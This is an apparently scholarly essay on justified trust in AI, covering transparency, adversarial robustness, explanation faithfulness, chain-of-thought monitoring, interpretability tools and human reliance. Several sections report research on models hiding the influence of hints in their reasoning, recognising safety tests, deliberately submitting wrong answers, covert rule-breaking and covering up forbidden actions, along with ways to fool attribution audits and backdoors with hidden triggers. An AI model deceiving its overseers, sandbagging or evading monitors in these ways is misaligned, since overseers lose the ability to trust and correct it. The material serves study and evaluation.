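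Even in stable conditions, a track record takes a long time to build. A system that fails once in every 1,000 inputs still has about a 5 per cent chance of handling 3,000 in a row without a failure. Building a record takes even longer for rare events. A grid model may have been used in only two or three severe ice storms, and the operators cannot wait for more before deciding whether to follow its advice in the next one.

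Interpretability could help engineers predict errors before any occurred, for example by revealing that the grid model relied on a pattern of demand from before most homes had solar panels. Testing is another remedy. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised controlled trials would expose the unnecessary cancer operations, and a trial measures results without explaining the algorithm. Their objection therefore supports continued testing as much as interpretability.

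### Grounds to contest a decision

People affected by a decision, by contrast, need a way to challenge it. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to be arrested after release. In a 2021 talk based on her paper, Rudin describes how Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. The calculation uses more than 130 factors. If 1 per cent of entries are wrong, about 73 per cent of calculations will contain at least one error. Even if the program had a good record overall, it could still leave Rodriguez with no way to challenge his own score.

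To challenge a COMPAS score, a person would need to know what information the program used and how a correction would change the result. COMPAS is proprietary, so its owner could disclose much of this without any advance in interpretability. Rudin also reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes, which anyone could check by hand, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

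Véliz and colleagues also worry about value judgements hidden in a recommendation. An opaque system that recommends chemotherapy may give more weight to a long life than to avoiding pain, and neither doctor nor patient could tell. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is a lack of choice, and that patients can choose according to their own values if the system ranks several treatments and the doctor explains their risks. This would help, but the patient might still not know which values determined the ranking, or why some treatments are missing from it.

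Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable prediction cannot settle what to do. If a system correctly warns that a premature baby has a high risk of infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Similarly, a reliable model might correctly predict that cutting off one district's power would prevent a wider blackout, but residents could still ask why the utility chose their district. The utility can give the reasons for its policy without explaining every calculation in the model.

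### Disclosure and its costs

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that more disclosure will help people place their trust well. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) argues that people need trust because guarantees are always incomplete. Auditors can check a company's accounts, but someone has to trust the auditors. She also warns that official targets can distort the work they are meant to measure. Schools that must publish exam results have a reason to choose easier exams. An AI vendor that must publish an accuracy figure has a similar reason to choose an easier test.

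In *Trust and Transparency*, a later lecture in the same series, O'Neill argues that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. People who know their words will become public may leave out awkward facts or write reports that mean very little. Disclosure therefore cannot replace honesty and competence. At most, it helps outsiders judge whether an organisation has them.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must justify themselves to the public may stop acting on reasons that only another expert would understand. For years the website Charity Navigator rated charities largely on how little they spent on administration. This led charities to employ too few people to do their work well, though the measure looked sensible to donors. Similarly, experienced grid operators who had to defend every decision publicly might stop overriding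 the AI when they sensed trouble but could not say exactly why.

Transparency can also mislead people who have the wrong idea of how experts work. Moore (2018) discusses the philosopher Stephen John's argument that many people judge scientists against an idealised picture of research, so they may reject sound findings when they see how scientists behave. John's example is "Climategate", the controversy over climate scientists' leaked emails. An AI company that published every failed test could likewise look worse than a careless rival that had run few tests.

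Nguyen accepts that transparency is sometimes necessary, especially where powerful people have opportunities for corruption. He also distinguishes disclosure to other experts from disclosure to the public, and considers public disclosure more intrusive. A vendor could give independent engineers its full test results and give the public a shorter account of the system's uses, limits and serious failures. The public would then depend on the engineers, so it would need reason to think they are competent and independent. O'Neill and Nguyen show that disclosure is not enough for justified trust and can sometimes undermine it, but neither shows that a regulator could do without disclosure.

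### Trust or mere reliance?

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a bridge, but cannot trust it. In their view, trust involves expecting someone to honour a commitment, and a machine has no motives or responsibilities. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* notes a related argument that trust in AI depends more on human than on technical aspects.

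One answer is that trust in a system can be indirect. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* quotes Starke and colleagues, who argue that people may trust a medical AI system because they trust its developers and regulators. Another is to define trust without mentioning motives. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* defines it as giving a system discretionary power over a particular task. Its experts agree that this exposes people to risk and that only well-grounded trust should be encouraged.

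Whichever word is used, the grid operator needs to know whether the system's advice is good enough to act on. But the choice of word affects where people should look for the evidence. If the proper objects of trust are the vendor and the regulator, then their honesty, competence and legal responsibilities matter as much as anything inside the model, and outsiders need disclosure to assess them.

### Why an adversary changes the case

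Suppose the grid system gives bad advice on 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs. Over 10,000 inputs, the operators should expect about ten failures, scattered across different days and mostly at times when the grid has power to spare. An attacker who has a copy of the system and tries 10,000 ordinary inputs should also expect to find about ten. The chance of finding none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

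An attacker can find a single input that makes the system fail and save it for the coldest night of the year. The system would still handle 99.9 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly, but it would fail every time the attacker used that one.

This assumes that the attacker can recognise a failure, reproduce it and get the chosen input into the real system. It also assumes that the attacker searches at random. An attacker who learned from each response would probably need fewer attempts. If the system were 100 times more reliable, the chance of finding a failure in 10,000 attempts would fall to about 10 per cent, but an attacker who could make a million attempts should again expect to find ten failures.

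Past reliability is poor evidence of how a system will behave under attack, because the attacker chooses the inputs. Extrinsic trust depends on the evaluation matching later use, and an attacker has an incentive to make them differ. In the extreme case, a model with a backdoor can have a perfect record until someone activates its hidden trigger, and that record helps the attacker by persuading people to install the model. O'Neill describes fraudsters who likewise cultivate trust in order to betray it.

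A reliabilist can reply that reliability can include resistance to attack. Durán defines reliability as a system's tendency to produce correct results across an appropriate range of cases, not merely its track record. If that range includes attacks, tests by skilled attackers become part of the evidence. Jacovi and colleagues similarly allow for special tests of adversarial robustness. But testers can try only the attacks they think of, and an adaptive attacker can study the defence and design a new attack. How often such attacks succeed against deployed systems is an empirical question.

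A mathematical guarantee like those Britain's Safeguarded AI programme seeks would be stronger evidence, because it would cover every input within stated limits, including any an attacker chose. Protection can also come from outside the model. A utility might restrict access to its system and install equipment that blocks any command that would overload a power line. Justified trust therefore requires that the people, software and equipment together can withstand attack, even if the model alone cannot.

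Publishing the details of a defence can help attackers, which is another reason to give some information only to regulators and independent testers.

### Which properties are necessary, and for whom

Explanations, disclosure and resistance to attack are not enough to justify trust in an AI system, because a system could have all three and still forecast badly. Whether each is necessary depends on what a person has to decide. An operator must judge a particular piece of advice, a regulator must judge whether a system is fit for use, and a citizen may want to challenge a decision.

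| Property | Operator | Regulator | Affected citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explainability** | Helpful, because other evidence can also show which advice to doubt | Helpful for investigating failures | Necessary for contesting an individual decision, though the reasons and the information used may be enough |
| **Interpretability** | Helpful, usually through the engineers who maintain the system | Helpful, especially where tests cannot cover rare events or new attacks | Helpful only indirectly, through experts |
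| **Transparency** | Necessary as regards tested uses, limits and known failures | Necessary, including evidence from development and testing | Necessary as regards the use of AI and the way to challenge it; experts can examine the rest |
| **Adversarial resilience** | Necessary for the whole arrangement if attackers can reach it | Necessary on the same condition, with tests by skilled attackers as evidence | Necessary on the same condition, though citizens depend on others to check |

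## Do explanation methods report what the model actually did?

An explanation gives an operator reason to follow a system's advice, or a citizen reason to contest it, only if the explanation accurately reflects what determined the output. People can find an invented reason more convincing than the real one, so researchers test explanations by experimenting on the model.

Suppose the grid system recommends starting a gas-fired station, and its explanation cites falling wind output. Researchers can test the explanation by entering a forecast of steady wind and seeing whether the recommendation changes. They can also add an influence of their own, such as a note recommending the gas station, and check whether the explanation mentions the note when it affects the recommendation. To test the explanation method itself, they can build a model whose mechanism they know and see whether the method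 identifies it.

### Scores for each input

*Feature attribution* methods give each input, or feature, a number for its contribution to an output. One of the best known, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the features and the winnings are the model's score. The Shapley value of feature i is:

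φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S, so the last bracket is the change in score when feature i joins the group. The fraction weights these changes so that every order in which the features could join counts equally.

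Take a bank whose model scores loan applicants using income and debt. For one applicant, the score is 0.5 with neither feature, 0.7 with income alone, 0.4 with debt alone and 0.8 with both. With only two features, each weight is ½:

- **Income:** ½ × (0.7 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.3
- **Debt:** ½ × (0.4 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0

The two values add up to 0.3, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither. Shapley values always add up in this way, which is part of their appeal.

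Debt lowered the applicant's score by 0.1 when the model had no income figure and raised it by 0.1 when it had one. The two effects cancelled out, which left a zero beside "debt" in the explanation. If the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.75, this applicant gets the loan with both features but would not get it on income alone. The debt figure therefore decided the case, though an applicant who saw the zero would probably conclude that debt made no difference.

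A different model that ignored debt, scoring 0.5 without income and 0.8 with it, would produce exactly the same Shapley values. The values are correct for both models, but a regulator could not tell from them whether the bank uses debt, because averaging removes that information. The regulator could recover it by calculating how much the effect of one feature depends on the other, which is 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.2 for the first model and zero for the second. This is easy with two features, but with 20 there are 190 pairs to check and more than a million possible groups, so in practice software often estimates even the ordinary Shapley values from a sample.

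The values also do not show the applicant what to do next. They compare the model's output with and without the debt figure, but the applicant wants to know what would happen if the debt were smaller.

Even "income alone" needs interpreting, because most models cannot run with a value missing. SHAP commonly fills in debt figures from other applicants and averages the scores. The answer then depends on which applicants the bank chose for comparison, and some of the combinations never occur in reality, such as a student's income with a company director's mortgage. LIME, another common method, has a similar problem. It makes many small changes to an applicant's details, records the scores, fits a weighted sum to them and uses the weights as the explanation.

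### How a biased model can pass inspection

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights in image classifiers with random ones and found that some attribution methods still produced almost the same heat maps of "important" pixels. Those maps could not have reflected what the models had learned.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues then showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer could control the explanation. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers trained a detector to spot these cases and send them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model handled the real ones. In a demonstration with US criminal-justice records, the decisions on real cases depended only on race, but LIME's explanations mostly pointed to an irrelevant feature added as a decoy. The attack also worked on SHAP,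 though less completely.

Carmichael and Scheirer, in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023), proposed a way to detect a model that treats artificial cases differently from real ones. But a company can also mislead an auditor without changing its model. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023) that a company could choose the comparison cases so that a sensitive feature such as sex appeared to matter less, and still pass statistical checks on the sample. An auditor could prevent this by drawing the comparison cases independently, but would need access to the company's data. A feature attribution supplied by the company is therefore weak evidence of how its model makes decisions if the company has a reason to mislead.

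### Does resistance to attack make a model easier to explain?

An ordinary image classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered photographs imperceptibly until a classifier mislabelled them, then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs and their wrong labels. The labels looked like mistakes to a person, but the new classifier recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance because it had learned from patterns that the researchers could not see.

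Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on patterns that an attacker can reverse with tiny changes. The model has to use larger features instead, so the pixels that most affect its prediction line up better with what people see in the picture, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019).

This improvement comes from changing the model. The attribution method is no more faithful than before, and its explanations of a model that resists attack can still be wrong. The benefit does not extend reliably beyond images, because the training can also have the opposite effect, according to the 2026 review of interpretability, control and robustness. A developer who wants both properties has to test for each.

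### The reasoning that a model writes

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called *chain of thought*. It reads like an explanation, and many researchers take it for one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems.

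A model's written reasoning comes from the same opaque network as its answer. The reasoning can affect the answer, because each new word depends on the words before it, but so can anything in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as a suggested answer could sway a model without ever appearing in its reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* criticizes how people have used this result, but agrees that it rules out the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

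*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, mentioned such cues in their reasoning significantly more often than other models did. It is harder to establish how often they do so. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with hints pointing to a wrong option. If a model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as the cause and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

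Across 41,832 runs, the models switched their answers in response to hints in the text 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference between models.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, made these judgements by deciding whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young tried a second procedure, which accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. This procedure gave an overall figure of 82.6 per cent, and the two procedures gave very different results for some hints.

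| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

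The gap for the professor hint probably arises because reasoning can mention the professor and then justify the answer on other grounds. Whether that counts as faithful depends on the definition. The wording of the hints also matters. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but reports that Chen and colleagues, using the same six kinds of hint in 2025, found 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model and the judging criteria may also have differed. A single percentage is therefore of little use for judging a model without details of the test.

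Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. By a rough count of keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces in Young's test referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93 per cent of its reasoning traces and none of its answers. Acknowledgement can also vary with the kind of hint. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

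*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary prompts without planted hints, though at low rates.

### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

A model can act on a clue such as "the professor says B" without writing anything about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR tested what happens when using the clue takes work. It gave three models mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts. Each prompt also contained one of 131 clues, some of which were themselves puzzles. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

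In 21,272 runs where the model could not use the clue without written reasoning, the researchers found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This is a much better result than in the hint tests, but the researchers used a looser standard, counting a trace as faithful if it contained every major step, even if it lied about where the steps came from. In one of METR's examples, a model works through the clue's arithmetic but attributes it to a dream. When the researchers counted a trace as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

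The right standard depends on the use. Someone refused a loan needs to know the true source of the decision. A security team may only need to notice that something odd has happened. METR tested this too, by giving a second model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The second model detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that did not. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, a detector with these rates would raise about 39 alarms for every real case, so somebody would still have to investigate them.

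Other experiments confirm that a model's written reasoning can affect what it does. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a method that inserts errors into the reasoning and measures whether they carry through to what the model writes next, and relates the effect to task difficulty. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research edited reasoning traces in which models had said they were probably being tested. Removing these remarks made covert rule-breaking more common, and adding them made it less common. In the same research, a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning and then submitted only five, changing two of them to wrong ones.

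METR's reassuring result holds only as long as models need to write down their reasoning, and they seem to need this less than they used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites experiments in which models settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it.

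One remedy is to produce the answer directly from the stated reasoning. In a method called Faithful CoT, the model translates a question into computer code, and running the code produces the answer. The steps therefore cause the result, but the translation may still be wrong, and few questions about, say, a patient's best treatment can be translated into code.

### Reading the inside of a model

If the text omits the cause, researchers can look for it in the *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. The linear probes in IARPA's TrojAI programme did this for a single known pattern. Mapping everything a model represents is much harder, because one *neuron*, the smallest unit of the network, often responds to several apparently unrelated things.

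A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites the activations at one point, x, as a sum of learned patterns:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern that researchers hope will match one concept, each f is the strength of that pattern in this case, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for using many patterns at once, so nearly every f is zero. The few patterns with a nonzero f are the active *features*. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

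TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (2025) describes a feature in Claude that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic researchers strengthened it, Claude brought the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant. This is a *causal intervention*, which tests whether a feature affects the output. A label alone cannot show this, because a feature may be active without affecting the output. Researchers can also suppress a feature, or copy activations from one run into another, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. The evidence is strongest when the intervention is small, since a large one may push the network into a state it would never otherwise reach.

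*Circuit tracing* follows the connections from one feature to the next until they reach the output. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The trace showed that features for rhyming words were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. A reader could not have learned this from the poem, and findings like it make interpretability attractive as a source of faithful explanations.

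Sparse autoencoders have disappointed many users. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), an overview for general readers, reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model's features. A feature that researchers had named "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. Sparse autoencoders may also be less necessary than researchers thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions in terms of a model's own neurons can be just as sparse, and traced circuits directly through those neurons.

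### Translating activity into words

Newer methods translate a model's activations into ordinary language. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, as The Decoder explains. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to preserve information about it.

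Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method on a test in which the model learned that an engineer with a secret affair planned to shut it down. The model declined to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but the translated activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the translations indicated that the model recognised a test in more than 5 per cent of cases. In most of the evaluations, the written reasoning hardly mentioned it. If the translations are right, the model's stated reasons were an incomplete account of why it behaved well.

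The descriptions may still be wrong. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description could help rebuild the numbers while adding plausible details that were not there. It could also describe something the model represented but did not use.

The *Jacobian lens* gives shorter readings. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts produces a fixed rule for turning a middle layer's activations into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It better revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the result as preliminary.

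Asking the model what is going on inside it would be simpler. Researchers test whether this works by injecting the internal activity associated with a concept into a model and asking it whether it notices anything. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year of such experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors could explain much of the apparent self-knowledge, although outsiders cannot run the same tests on the most advanced commercial models.

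### Do the readings explain behaviour?

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers risk the same mistake, because attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. It recommends that researchers treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is and compare it with explicit alternatives. A random network is a useful control, because a method that produces the same sort of explanation for it has not yet shown that its explanation of a trained network reflects what that network learned.

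Passing that control would show that a method responds to something the model learned, but not that its output explains any particular behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations more directly, by whether they help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different.

The researchers' software looks for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function whose two inputs were called "max" and "min". Its explanation gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the software renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The experiment shows that the names caused the mistake, without relying on Gemma's own account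 of its reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave AI agents the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked them to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing it if the rate of the behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 points or less. Some agents had only the conversation and the edit, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an *activation oracle*, a model that answers questions about another model's activations.

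None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predicting agents from three companies, and an overnight search by another AI system for better ways to use the tools did not change the result. The agents did take the tools' readings into account, which helped in some cases and misled them in others, but the readings seldom contained what the agents needed. The readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but those from natural language autoencoders stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

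DARPA had this gap in mind when it asked AI Forge's researchers for testable causal claims. The result does not show that the tools are useless. The same kinds of tool clearly helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a specific quirk. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the agents intervene on the model, since an agent that could might simply run the experiment. But a tool's success at finding a planted mechanism evidently does not guarantee that it will work on behaviour nobody planted.

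Developers and regulators with access to the model can currently find the cause of its behavior more dependably by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. A complete investigation costs $1 to $2. It shows which parts of the prompt mattered but not how the network used them, and it can miss causes the investigator did not think to vary.

Karvonen and colleagues also used their results to train models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including cases from a different source of prompts, but training them to give open explanations produced mixed results. The improvement on new cases is encouraging because earlier training has often failed to carry over. In a study by Hase and Potts, a method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints gained only 2 on more general questions.

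### Complete understanding or useful tools

Two leading groups have responded to these difficulties by lowering their immediate ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were shifting from reverse-engineering whole models to specific safety problems on which they could measure progress. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. It had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. According to Lindsey, it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

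Lindsey's reasons are mostly about need. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers want monitors that read activations directly. Investigators also want to know what led Claude and other systems to carry out cyberattacks on real targets and try to cover up forbidden actions. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. An operator or regulator could use them to justify closer scrutiny of a system, but a reading that shows no problem would be weak grounds for trust.

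Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, thinks the field is giving up on full understanding too soon. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts mainly because researchers had poor tools and did not look hard enough for what the concepts had in common. The standard example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

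Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, quotes preliminary figures from Cammarata's essay for Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model. Cammarata counted the positive and negative activity of each neuron separately. About 90 per cent of these halves had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata also argues that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining one part of it, because understanding each neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing.

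The advance is smaller than the headline numbers suggest. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, and Mowshowitz points out that this is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent for Qwen. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) gives a fairer comparison, reporting that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL now have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, and most of the uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning.

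That is also the main objection of Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) quotes Nanda as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda said that the essay's definition of a single meaning was too loose. Nanda also doubts that labels for individual neurons would provide a guarantee, because a neuron that looks harmless could form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with others. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper. Karvonen and colleagues' test could settle part of the dispute by showing whether an agent with these neuron labels can predict the effect of changing the prompt better than one that sees only the conversation.

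## Do explanations help people rely on AI when they should?

An accurate explanation is useful to a grid operator only if it helps the operator follow good advice and override bad advice. In many experiments, explanations made people follow AI systems more often without making them much better at spotting the systems' mistakes. The exceptions give some idea of when an explanation is worth having.

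### Explanations and reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results. They found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that about 4 per cent of the variation in trust is associated with explainability (0.20² = 0.04).

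Most of the variation therefore comes from other sources. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed people their carbon footprints. Users appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers, not a for-profit company, had built it.

The results behind this average also vary widely, and Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in another similar study could easily be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. They also concentrated on non-generative systems, such as image classifiers and decision trees, so the result may not hold for chatbots.

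Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. A correlation between explanations and trust doesn't show that the trust is well placed. If explanations worked perfectly, they would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, so the overall correlation could be close to zero. Explanations that persuaded people to trust every system would produce a much stronger correlation.

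### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on AI appropriately, researchers have to compare people's decisions with the right answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that did so. Ten used the traditional measures, which are *over-reliance* (accepting wrong advice) and *under-reliance* (rejecting right advice).

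These measures have a weakness. If an operator and an AI system both reach the right answer, the operator counts as relying on the system appropriately, even if the operator paid no attention to it. Another ten studies therefore looked at how the advice changed people's minds. People decide on their own, see the AI's advice and then decide again, which gives two further measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
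- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose a system advises grid operators on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a line is safe to keep in service, and is right on 80 of them. On their own, the operators would get 70 right: 60 of the 80 the system gets right and 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. They then see the system's advice, with or without explanations, and keep every answer the system agrees with.

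| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| All advice accepted, out of 100 | 92 | 98 |
| Final decisions that are right | 80 | 80 |
| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 20 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

With explanations, the operators accept the system's advice 98 times instead of 92, and a survey would probably find that they trust it more, but their accuracy stays the same. They accept three more pieces of good advice, but also three more pieces of bad advice. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the operators make 76 + 4 = 80 right decisions without explanations and 79 + 1 = 80 with them.

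They would also score 80 by accepting everything. They would score only 70 alone, so a study that compared them with unaided operators would correctly find that AI with explanations helps, even though the explanations contributed nothing. If the explanations had worked as intended, the operators might have accepted 79 pieces of correct advice and only 8 pieces of wrong advice. Acceptance would have fallen to 87, and accuracy would have risen to 91.

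Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Keeping an unsafe power line in service could cause a blackout, while switching off a safe one may only waste money. In tasks with more than two options, someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one, so accuracy is more likely to rise when people accept more advice.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 involved people who knew little about the task, and seven used simulated AI systems instead of real ones.

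### Experiments with earlier systems

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identified a problem with earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. The AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent, so it would have been better to leave the decisions to the AI.

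Bansal and colleagues chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, they offered bonuses that nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, so they and the AI were correcting some of each other's mistakes. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI gave 88 per cent, not a significant difference. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either.

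On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the example of the 100 questions. DARPA's XAI programme had reported that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues found the same on the book reviews.

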